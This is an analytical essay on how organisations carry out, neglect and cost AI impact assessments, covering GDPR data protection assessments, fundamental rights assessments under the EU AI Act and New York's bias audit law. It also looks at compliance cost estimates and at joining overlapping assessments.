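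Evasion only partly explains the low numbers. Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. That helped applicants if the tools were biased, but did harm if they were fairer than the recruiters who took over. Researchers can't tell which happened, because employers who drop a tool have no audit to publish.

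### A report without readers

A consultant in Belgium told the interviewers that organisations set a finished DPIA aside and eventually forget it. Most others who discussed internal circulation said they did share reports, for instance with the project team or senior managers. Only five participants reported publishing them. Ten said organisations do not publish them, and one explained that the reports contain confidential information.

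Few people return to the document later. Most participants who named an interval thought organisations should review a DPIA every year, but six said organisations never review them after completion. The remedies can also be forgotten. Of the 11 participants who discussed whether anyone checks that the remedies are in place, some followed up themselves, while others had little or no way to find out. Consultants often leave after delivering their recommendations.

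Assessments that nobody uses still take time to write, and the AI Act requires more assessments. Five of the 26 participants had already carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), two of them with the Dutch government's method. Several participants worried about what a risk specialist in Germany called "assessment fatigue". The specialist described the FRIA as "just one more thing to do". Tired teams copy their previous answers, so adding a new form can lower the quality of existing assessments. But a data protection specialist in Sweden welcomed the extra duties, saying that people in IT are very reluctant to do the right thing without them.

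Publication does not guarantee readers either. New York employers have to post their audit results, yet Gerchick and colleagues describe extensive difficulty finding them. A job applicant has less time and may not know the law exists, so they are unlikely to do better than the researchers.

### The missing patients and job applicants

Of the 21 participants who discussed consulting the people whose data an organisation uses, 11 said it rarely or never happens. An auditor in Poland had never done it because clients saw no reason to. A lawyer in Kenya cited the cost of consulting what may be millions of customers, and a Dutch consultant cited the confidentiality of new products. Five did consult people, through surveys, questionnaires and focus groups, and six turned to the employee council, which is practical when the data is about staff.

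These are understandable reasons for not asking everyone, but an organisation can still ask ten people. The hospital could invite eight patients over 75 and two relatives to spend an afternoon with the triage nurses. The patients might say that they play down their pain to avoid being a nuisance, which would affect any software that relies on a patient's own description of the complaint. The supplier's test data would probably not contain that explanation.

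When assessors do not involve the people affected, they tend to focus on the risks they know. Participants said that many assessments concentrate on risks to the organisation, such as fines. One said that many colleagues think only of outside hackers, although an organisation can also harm people by using their data as it intended.

Legislators can make the same omission when they design an assessment. The New York audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a flawless audit of a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. According to PYMNTS, many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, which makes the required comparison difficult.

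### No check and no penalty

New York gave the job of enforcing its law to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly handles matters such as deceptive sales practices and workers' rights. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. The department took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints.

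In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, partly explained the lack of complaints. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer who had allegedly broken the law. A department that waits for complaints will find few violations if the complaints don't reach it.

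The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had identified one problem, while the staff identified at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had also taken the 32 names from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had posted an audit, so its review missed the majority of employers, which had published nothing.

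The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

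The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, described a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and chatbots. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

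Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day could make the bias audit law expensive to ignore, but only if employers expect to pay them. The department rarely took enforcement action in the past, and when it did, it did not check whether employers had corrected the problem. A few published fines for missing audits would be better evidence that enforcement has changed than a new strategy.

Public bodies can neglect assessments too. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms, and only three met its basic requirements. In October 2024 it published a survey of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the 433 were in the government's public register of algorithms. Some were still experiments, for which an assessment may not yet have been compulsory. But the Dutch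 government was an early supporter of such assessments and had its own method from 2021, so a lack of awareness or tools does not explain the gap very well.

### Why sincere people produce paperwork

Few of the people in these studies set out to deceive anyone. Three scholars have explained how well-meaning organisations can produce empty assessments.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power studied the rapid growth of auditing in Britain. Auditors often can't judge directly whether a hospital treats patients well or a school teaches well, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and whether that system's records are in order. Organisations then put effort into records that an auditor can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures the public whether or not the service has improved. AstraZeneca's business units set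 up procedures before their ethics audit so that they would have something to show, much as Power would have predicted. In principle, the procedures could still be useful.

*Working Law* (2016), by the American sociologist Lauren Edelman, examines how employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without saying exactly what an employer had to do, so personnel managers and consultants developed policies, training courses and complaint procedures. These spread from company to company, and judges eventually began to treat their existence as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. In effect, the companies had helped write the standard by which courts judged them. On this theory, the danger with AI assessments is that an authority will accept a tidy FRIA as proof that a hospital protects its patients. The danger is greater when an organisation designs its own assessment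 method, because it also chooses the questions.

Ari Waldman, an American law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff in the technology industry. Many of the privacy staff cared about their work, but their companies limited them to tasks that did not threaten the business, and engineers were given privacy as a short checklist late in the design. The staff could be proud of a well-run programme while the products kept collecting as much data as before. This fits the interview study, where the most common benefit was compliance and the most common problems were organisational.

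A weakness of the theories is that they can explain almost any outcome. If an organisation does nothing, it can be called indifferent, and if it builds an elaborate programme, the programme can be called symbolic. Separating useful paperwork from ritual requires checking whether anything changed.

### What a weak record is still good for

Defenders of assessments can reply that even a bad one leaves a record that a court, a journalist or a regulator can later hold the organisation to. This is a good argument if outsiders can get the record and someone is willing to act on it.

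In 2017, for example, South Wales Police began to use live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took the force to court with the support of the civil liberties group Liberty. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was inadequate. The force had assumed in the DPIA that the system did not infringe people's right to private life. The judges found that it did, because individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore failed to examine the risks properly or set out measures against them.

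The force had also assessed the system's effect on equality, but had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but said the secrecy did not release a public authority from its own duty to check. A hospital that accepts a supplier's assurances about older patients without checking them could face the same criticism.

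The judges read the assessment and rejected it, which is the opposite of what Edelman feared. They could do so because the law specified what a DPIA must contain, so a gap in the document was itself a breach. But the case needed a determined claimant and experienced lawyers, and the ruling came about three years after the force first used the cameras. It declared the past use unlawful but did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under revised policies.

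In New York, outsiders had an easier start because employers must publish their results. Researchers collected the audits, the department reviewed some of them, and the Comptroller used the same companies to show that the department's review was poor. Had the 32 companies published nothing, they would have escaped this scrutiny, and nobody could have found the 17 potential violations. But the department refused to investigate those violations fully, so the regulator has so far been more embarrassed than the employers.

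### When AI writes the assessment

A detailed assessment used to be some evidence that a person had spent time thinking about a system. An AI model can now draft one in minutes, with fluent language and plausible risks, so length and polish are much weaker evidence of that thinking.

Developers were already copying risk descriptions before they had AI tools to draft them. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 450,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with AI models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from a small set of other cards. The paper also presents an AI tool that drafts a risk report from existing cards and about 600 real incidents. In a test with developers, designers and media professionals, the reports led people to choose a model for a given purpose more carefully. However, the team was testing its own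 tool, and the test was an exercise rather than a real purchase. Still, an AI draft that draws on real incidents is probably better than text copied from other cards.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the report appeared in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed, so they were probably not based on the sources that were removed.

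The department had accepted the report before an outside expert who knew the literature found the errors. Such experts never see most DPIAs, because organisations do not publish them. Invented references are among the easier faults to catch, and newer models produce fewer. An accurate but generic assessment is harder to detect because it contains no false statements.

Suppose the hospital's project manager asks an AI model for a FRIA of the triage software. The draft will probably include a paragraph on older patients whose heart attacks come without chest pain, because the problem is well known in medicine. It will not mention that one nurse works the night shift alone unless someone at the hospital thinks to add it. The hard part is learning facts like this from staff, and the manager may skip talking to the night nurses because the document already looks complete.

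An official at the market surveillance authority could not tell from the draft whether anyone at the hospital had thought about these patients. The official would learn more from the software's error rate for patients over 75 in the hospital's own records, the name of the person who checks that rate each month, and what that person did the last time it rose.

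## What assessments cost and how much of the cost is repeated work

Every assessment takes staff time, even if nobody reads it afterwards. In public debate, people put the cost of the AI Act in the billions of euros, and most of those figures come from one study from April 2021, more than three years before the Act entered into force. The arithmetic behind them can be checked by hand.

### How governments put a price on paperwork

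Many governments estimate the cost of a legal duty with the Standard Cost Model. They multiply an hourly rate by the hours a task takes, the number of organisations that have to do it, and how often each of them does it in a year. Then they subtract the cost of whatever the organisations would have done without the law:

burden = (hourly rate × hours × organisations × frequency) − cost of work they would have done anyway

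Officials who prepare EU laws follow the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) and estimate a law's cost by multiplying an hourly rate by the hours needed. The rate is the gross salary plus, by default, 25% for overheads, and the hours are those a "normally efficient" organisation would need. They also assume that every organisation obeys the law, so the result is the cost of full compliance. That assumption looks optimistic after New York's experience with bias audits. UK Government analysts also multiply an hourly rate by hours.

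In November 2025, for example, the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register AI systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) contains the calculation of what companies would save:

1. The EU has about 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them use AI, which makes 222,750.
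2. A third of these also develop AI (74,250), a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems (7,425), and at most a fifth of those could claim the exemption (1,485).
3. Each registration takes 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100.
4. The saving is 1,485 × €100, or €148,500 a year.

The figures in the first step and the hourly rate come from statistics, and staff rounded the hourly rate up. Everything in the second step is an assumption.

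The model covers only administrative costs, such as filling in forms, keeping records and sending reports. Under the toolbox, keeping a register of a factory's emissions is an administrative cost, but installing a filter to reduce them is an "adjustment cost", which officials estimate separately. For a safety plan, they count the time spent collecting information about risks and filing the plan, but not designing the evacuation. By the same logic, the hospital's burden from a FRIA includes the hours spent describing the danger to older patients but not the salary of a second night nurse, although the nurse would cost far more and do the patients more good.

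Waiting for approval can also be expensive. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement framework* (2026), the Australian government's version of the method, includes the cost of delay when a business can't start until a regulator decides on its application. For the supplier of the triage software, a few months in a notified body's queue could easily cost more than the paperwork.

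### Work that organisations would have done anyway

Officials can find out how long a form takes by asking people to time themselves, but the last term of the formula is always a judgement because nobody can observe what a hospital would have done without the law. An earlier edition of the Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement framework* (2024) gives the example of a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence, which might not increase costs because an airport has its own reasons to keep people off the runway.

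In an invented example, 400 hospitals each carry out one FRIA a year, which takes 50 hours at €40 an hour, for a total cost of €800,000. The burden is this total minus the cost of work the hospitals would have done anyway. If an official thinks they would have spent ten of the 50 hours on a similar review, the burden is €640,000. If the official thinks they would have spent 40 hours, it is €160,000, even though the law, the form and the hours are the same.

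To keep its model simple, the European Commission (2009) used one overall percentage for the work that businesses would do even if it were not required. Officials took this percentage from expert judgement or interviews with businesses, but businesses that want a duty abolished have a reason to say they would do none of the work voluntarily.

The subtraction leaves only the work that organisations do because of the law, and getting them to do that work is the purpose of an assessment duty. A hospital that would have examined the software carefully anyway has almost no burden, while one that would have examined nothing has the full 50 hours. A low figure can therefore mean that the law is efficient or that it changes very little.

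### One study and the claims that grew out of it

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimated what five proposed requirements would cost the maker of one reference AI system with a development cost of €170,000.

| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
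| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total is 17% of the system's value. It covers 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour (€10,977), an additional employee at one-fifth time (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and extra data (€500). Documents and information for users, the parts closest to paperwork, make up 27%. Most of the money goes on testing and supervising the system, and a maker cannot avoid that work by merging forms.

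These figures include work that companies would have done anyway. To estimate how much, Renda and colleagues ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data, reasoning that data-heavy businesses already follow similar rules such as the GDPR. They assumed that the top-ranked sector, information technology, would avoid half the cost, and that the others would avoid proportionately less but largely catch up by 2025. In health care, these assumptions reduce the cost by 7% in 2020 and 43% in 2025, so the same tasks cost about €27,200 in 2020 and €16,800 in 2025. Across all sectors, the reduction in 2025 is 36%, which leaves €18,629 per system, or 11% of the system's value.

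Three months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. The €31 billion matches a row in Renda and colleagues' projections for the EU, the one that combines their higher market forecast with every AI system in use and subtracts nothing. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the think tank that led the study objected that the main duties would apply to only about 10% of systems and that most companies already do some of the work. The study's own figures show how much each objection matters:

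| What the total covers | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, nothing subtracted | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, less work done anyway | €24.2 billion |
| The 10% that are high-risk, less work done anyway | €2.4 billion |

The high-risk duties did not apply in any of these years, so nobody can check the three totals against real spending. The 10% is also an assumption, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%. Even at 15%, the last row would be €3.6 billion, far below €31 billion.

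The fall of almost 20% in investment seems to come from the 17%, which CEPS quotes Mueller as applying to all spending on AI. DataGuidance does the same in a headline that puts the cost of complying at 17% of all investment in AI. The 17% is the yearly cost of compliance for one reference system as a share of that system's value. Turning it into a fall in investment would require an estimate of how many projects companies drop when each becomes more expensive, which Renda and colleagues did not attempt. The annexes to the UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* point out that their study calculated only compliance costs, not wider market effects such as higher prices or greater consumer trust. Mueller's €31 billion also leaves out forgone investment, according to a passage of the report that Portfolio Adviser quotes.

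Mueller also warned, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small or mid-sized company that deploys a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS thinks this figure adds the study's estimates of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Act requires only providers to have such a system, so a company that only uses someone else's AI would pay neither.

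For providers, the dispute is also about what they would have done anyway. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left quality management systems out of their estimate because most AI makers already had one, and said that including the cost would be "misleading". The triage supplier fits this reasoning, because medical device law already requires it to have such a system. A start-up that sells recruitment software may not have one, and for it Mueller's figure is closer to the truth than zero. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's analysis and the Center's, and asked the Commission to elaborate on several points.

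The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the original AI Act proposal, estimated total costs of €100 million to €500 million a year for providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. None of the 2021 estimates includes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because the Commission had not proposed one.

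### The savings from the Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission reused its 2021 totals to estimate what companies and authorities would save if Parliament and the Council adopted its Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties start later | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
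| One EU office supervises certain systems instead of 27 countries | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for companies just above the small-business limit | 1,250 companies × 25% × €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| Exempt systems need no registration | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |
| **Total** | | **€297–433 million** |

Between half and three quarters of the total saving comes from the staff training duty. Commission staff reasoned that companies train people to use AI anyway, and estimated that the duty raises their spending by up to €1,000 on average. If the true figure is €500, the saving falls by €111 million. If companies would have given all the training without the duty, this part of the saving disappears.

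The 34% in the second row is the rise in costs that companies would face if the duties began before harmonised standards were ready. It comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare early for the Act. A fifth of them expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as zero. Among those that answered, it is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Neither average is very reliable, because the percentages could come from a survey of as few as 15 companies. The final law has fixed dates, so companies will save this money only if the standards are ready by then.

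The €8,000 in the fourth row is the 2021 estimate for documents and user information, with nothing subtracted for existing practice. The number of companies, 1,250, also looks wrong. Under the staff paper's stated assumptions, the EU has 38,000 such companies, 41% of them use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies. The error makes little difference to the total, but it suggests that nobody checked the sums carefully.

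The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects more broadly in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that the Commission counted savings and no costs. Going without a register of exempt systems would save each company €100, but authorities may have to spend more on finding companies that have wrongly exempted themselves, and the public would lose information. Governments would have to pay for some of the AI training they are supposed to encourage. Companies that prepared early for the original deadline may have to adapt again. The Centre also points out that the Commission's own toolbox tells officials to weigh cost savings against indirect costs and lost benefits.

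The objection to the method is right, as the training duty shows. The Commission defines the €1,000 as the cost of things companies would do only because of the duty. So, apart from any record-keeping, the €222.75 million companies would save is money they would no longer spend on training their staff. Whether that is good for them depends on what the training was worth, which the Commission did not estimate. Commission staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the Act's protection of fundamental rights but put no value on the delay. In *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, De Gregorio and Ruschemeier make a similar criticism of the parallel proposal to amend the GDPR, which the staff paper discusses only in terms of businesses and their compliance costs. But the Delors Centre does not estimate the missing costs either, so it can show only that they might outweigh the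 savings.

The AI Act accounts for a small part of the projected savings from simplifying EU digital rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole digital package, and another €150 billion a year from a separate proposal for digital "business wallets". Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, finds no evidence that earlier EU programmes to reduce administrative burdens met their goals.

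### What organisations actually spend

All of these are forecasts. The closest evidence of actual spending comes from another question in the AI Pact survey, about the training duty, which had applied since February 2025. About 36% of respondents put their additional yearly cost at €10,000 or less, 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000. Large companies were overrepresented, and respondents gave estimates rather than figures from their accounts.

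A few researchers have counted the hours an assessment takes. The ethics audit at AstraZeneca took about 2,000 hours, or €80,000 at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour, and a professional services firm charges considerably more. The researcher who assessed the Canadian start-up's depression software needed between 1.5 and 20 hours for each framework, or €60 to €800, not counting the interviews. The range is so wide that an average would be meaningless, so an organisation has to know which kind of assessment it plans to do before it can estimate the cost.

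The burden is also heavier for small suppliers. A supplier with ten AI products can spread the €71,400 yearly cost of maintaining a quality management system over all of them, at €7,140 each. A supplier with one product worth €170,000 would pay 42% of the product's value every year. Ashurst's *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?* summarises a study for the European Parliament which also concluded that small firms and start-ups are the least able to absorb the cost of overlapping digital laws.

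No comparable figures appear to exist for municipalities, although they will have to carry out FRIAs for many of their systems. One reason is that the Commission's promise to offset new administrative burdens on businesses and citizens does not cover burdens on public authorities, or costs that Parliament and the Council add to a proposal. Both exclusions apply to the FRIA, which falls mainly on public bodies and was added to the Act during the negotiations, so officials had less reason to estimate its cost. Bruegel also notes that the EU institutions assess few of the amendments that Parliament and the Council approve. Municipalities that want to know what their FRIAs cost will have to record the staff time spent on them.

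### Four kinds of repetition

Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* reports that in October 2025 a study for the European Parliament described several cases of redundant impact assessments under the EU's digital laws. "Redundant" can mean four things, which need different remedies.

The most obvious waste is entering the same facts more than once. The hospital needs the software's purpose, the number of patients, the staffing at night and the supplier's accuracy figures for its DPIA, FRIA and voluntary ethics review. One person could collect these facts once and store them where all three teams can find them. But if the shared record then gives two night nurses instead of one, all three assessments will be wrong, and there will be no discrepancy between them to reveal the mistake.

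Repeating a judgement can be worthwhile when different people make it independently. If the data protection officer and a geriatrician each rate the danger to older patients without seeing the other's answer, a difference between their ratings is useful information. When one project manager rates the same danger in three forms, the second and third ratings are just copies. The laws may also require different judgements under similar headings, and lawyers disagree about how far the FRIA repeats the DPIA.

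Showing the same evidence to another auditor costs the supplier more than it costs the hospital. The supplier's engineers may have to find, export and explain the same access logs for a security auditor in March and again for a notified body in June. Filing the logs neatly is not enough to solve this, because the second auditor would also need to accept the first one's work.

Sending a result to another authority takes little time if the authorities accept the same document, but a lot if each has its own form and follow-up questions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for cybersecurity incident reports, so that organisations would report once instead of to several authorities. According to the Delors Centre, six member states, including France and Germany, opposed it and feared it would complicate reporting. Others worried about the security of a central platform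 and whether it would work with national systems.

### When the laws themselves overlap

An organisation can remove some repeated work itself, but the rest depends on how the laws relate to each other. *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification* (Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from the Weizenbaum Institute and the German Society for Law and Informatics, sorts overlapping EU rules into three categories.

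Some rules run in parallel without conflict, so an organisation can follow them all and loses only time. Braun and colleagues include in this group the provider's risk management, the FRIA and the DPIA, as well as the GDPR's register of data processing and the AI Act's record-keeping duties. They want legislators to adopt a "once-only" principle, which would let compliance with a duty in one law count for the others if certain conditions are met. They also suggest that authorities recognise comparable audits under different laws and use common templates. They think small and medium-sized companies would gain the most, since paperwork costs them relatively more.

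Other rules conflict, or may conflict because their relationship is unclear. Legislators often write that one law applies "without prejudice to" another, which leaves the courts to decide which prevails, and that can take years. Whether the hospital owes a FRIA at all is unclear in this way. The hospital has to pay for legal advice on the question, and a joint form will not reduce that cost. Renda and colleagues excluded external legal advice and consultancy from their estimate, so the 2021 figures leave out much of the cost of this uncertainty.

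Braun and colleagues' remaining category covers rules that do not overlap but still affect each other, such as the AI Act and civil liability law. A court deciding whether the hospital was negligent may look to the AI Act for guidance, and nobody can predict how much weight it will give the Act. The hospital's lawyers may therefore want to review every sentence of the FRIA as if a patient's family might quote it at trial. This review makes the assessment slower to write and probably less frank.

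Braun and colleagues based the three categories on legal analysis and did not measure how much time organisations lose in each. Their approach is most useful for deciding what to try first. Where rules run in parallel without conflict, sharing work is safe in principle, and the remaining question is whether it saves enough time.

### How much time a joint form saves

A simple model, with invented numbers, gives a rough answer. Suppose an organisation has to carry out *n* assessments of the same system, and each needs the same *s* hours of fact-finding. It could collect the facts once in a joint form, but someone would have to spend *m* hours keeping the form in line with all the laws and templates behind it. Joining then saves:

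(n − 1) × s − m hours

Suppose the hospital's three assessments are the ethics review, the FRIA and the DPIA, and each needs the same 20 hours of fact-finding. The ethics review takes another 15 hours, the FRIA another 25 and the DPIA another 30. A different person spends five hours reviewing each assessment, and keeping the joint form current takes ten hours.

| | Three separate assessments | With a joint form |
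|---|---|---|
| Shared fact-finding | 3 × 20 = 60 hours | 20 hours |
| Each assessment's own work | 15 + 25 + 30 = 70 hours | 70 hours |
| Review | 3 × 5 = 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Keeping the joint form current | none | 10 hours |
| **Total** | **145 hours** | **115 hours** |

The hospital saves 30 hours, or 21%, which is worth €1,200 at €40 an hour. Even if the form needed no upkeep, it could save at most 40 hours, because it does not reduce the other 105. Halving the cost of these three assessments would mean cutting the hospital's own thinking or its reviews.

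Joining assessments adds work when they share too little. With three assessments and ten hours of upkeep, a joint form breaks even at five hours of shared fact-finding. If the assessments share only four hours, the form saves eight hours but takes ten to maintain, so the hospital loses two. Two assessments would need to share more than ten hours for a joint form to save time. Before it builds a form, the hospital should therefore check how many questions have the same answer, not just a similar heading.

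Organisations with many AI systems save more time, because the fact-finding recurs with every system while much of the upkeep does not. If the hospital assessed ten systems with the same form and the upkeep stayed at ten hours, it would save 390 hours.

The model also shows a weakness in the official estimates. When Renda and colleagues lowered their estimate of the AI Act's cost for companies that already comply with the GDPR, they in effect assumed that those companies would reuse their earlier work. Suppose the hospital has already completed its DPIA. If the FRIA team can use the facts in it, the FRIA adds 30 hours, or €1,200. If the team sits in another department and starts again, it adds 50 hours, or €2,000. The official method would subtract the 20 shared hours in both cases, but the hospital saves them only if the two teams share their work.

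## Joining the data protection and fundamental rights assessments

The hospital can reuse its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but only where the two overlap. For the triage software, they overlap considerably. The hospital must complete both, both describe the same emergency department, and the same employee may well write them.

The two assessments come from different kinds of law, however. Fazlioglu (2026) compares the laws in *EU AI Act*, written for the privacy association IAPP. She classes the AI Act as a product safety law that also takes individual rights into account, and the GDPR as a law that directly protects people's rights over their data. A DPIA therefore starts from the data and a FRIA from the AI system.

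| | DPIA (GDPR, Art. 35) | FRIA (AI Act, Art. 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Whoever decides why and how to process the data, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of an Annex III system, except one for critical infrastructure |
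| Object | The processing of the data | The use of the system in the deployer's own work |
| Rights covered | In law, all rights and freedoms; in practice, mostly data protection | All fundamental rights |
| Authority | Data protection authority, only if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, every time |
| Publication | Voluntary | No duty to publish the full document |

In several countries, one body is both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires the hospital to publish its full assessments, but a public authority that registers its use of a high-risk system in the EU database must enter a summary of each assessment.

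Some organisations must complete only one of the two assessments. A private company that sorts job applications with AI will normally need a DPIA but no FRIA, because it is not a public body and provides no public service. A fire service that uses software to rank smoke detector alarms may need a FRIA but no DPIA, if the software uses no personal data. The two assessments overlap only where the same organisation controls the personal data and uses the AI system, as the hospital does.

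Article 27(1) lists six things that a FRIA must contain:

- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- (b) the period during which it will use the system, and how often
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect in that particular setting
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider
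- (e) how the deployer will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint procedures

None of the six elements requires the deployer to justify using the system. Element (f) covers what happens once things go wrong, and the article does not require the deployer to consult patients or to decide, after the assessment, whether to go ahead. Under the GDPR, the hospital must examine whether its processing is necessary and proportionate, and must ask the people concerned for their views where appropriate. Joining the two assessments could therefore make the FRIA stronger as well as shorter.

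### One assessment or two

An October 2025 study for the European Parliament's industry committee, ITRE, criticised the poor fit between the DPIA and the FRIA, noting that the two laws place their duties on different organisations, judge risk differently and involve different authorities. The researchers accepted that this was not strictly a legal inconsistency, but thought it created burdens in practice and suggested joint templates.

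Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, objected to any talk of duplication. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already traced the origins of Article 27 and set out the main elements of a model template. Replying to the study, Mantelero argued that the overlap arises only under the conditions described above, that even then the law requires deployers to make the FRIA complement the DPIA, and that an organisation doing the same work twice has applied the two provisions badly. Mantelero also thought the study contradicted itself, because if the two laws address different organisations and different views of risk, their assessments have to differ.

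The study contrasted the GDPR, under which organisations judge risk in context, with the AI Act's fixed list of high-risk uses. Mantelero thinks this misses the purpose of Article 27. Annex III classifies emergency triage as high-risk in general, and each hospital then uses the FRIA to examine what the risk is in practice, given its own patients and staff.

Both sides have a stake in the answer. Mantelero, who led the working group behind Catalonia's FRIA method, noted that some of the study's writers belong to a law firm that advises technology companies. Mantelero fully supports the study's remedy of joint templates.

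They disagree about whether a good DPIA would make the FRIA unnecessary. The GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so a thorough DPIA of the triage software should already discuss unequal treatment of older patients. The better an organisation's DPIAs are, the more its FRIAs will repeat them. This is the best argument for the study's side, but it depends on DPIAs being much better than those in the interview study, where many assessments focused on risks to the organisation. Even a perfect DPIA would leave out people whose data the hospital does not process, and the market surveillance authority would not automatically receive it.

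Germany suggested the simpler solution of abolishing the FRIA, while parts of industry called for weaker fundamental rights duties throughout the AI Act. Abolition would save the hours spent on the assessment, but a public hospital would still be liable for violating fundamental rights, which bind it with or without Article 27. Without the assessment, it would be more likely to discover the problem in court, as South Wales Police did with its facial recognition.

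Civil society groups complained instead that the FRIA was too weak to begin with. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the FRIA's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for public participation and more transparency. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed the FRIA and the plan for an official questionnaire, but made ten recommendations for making the assessments effective.

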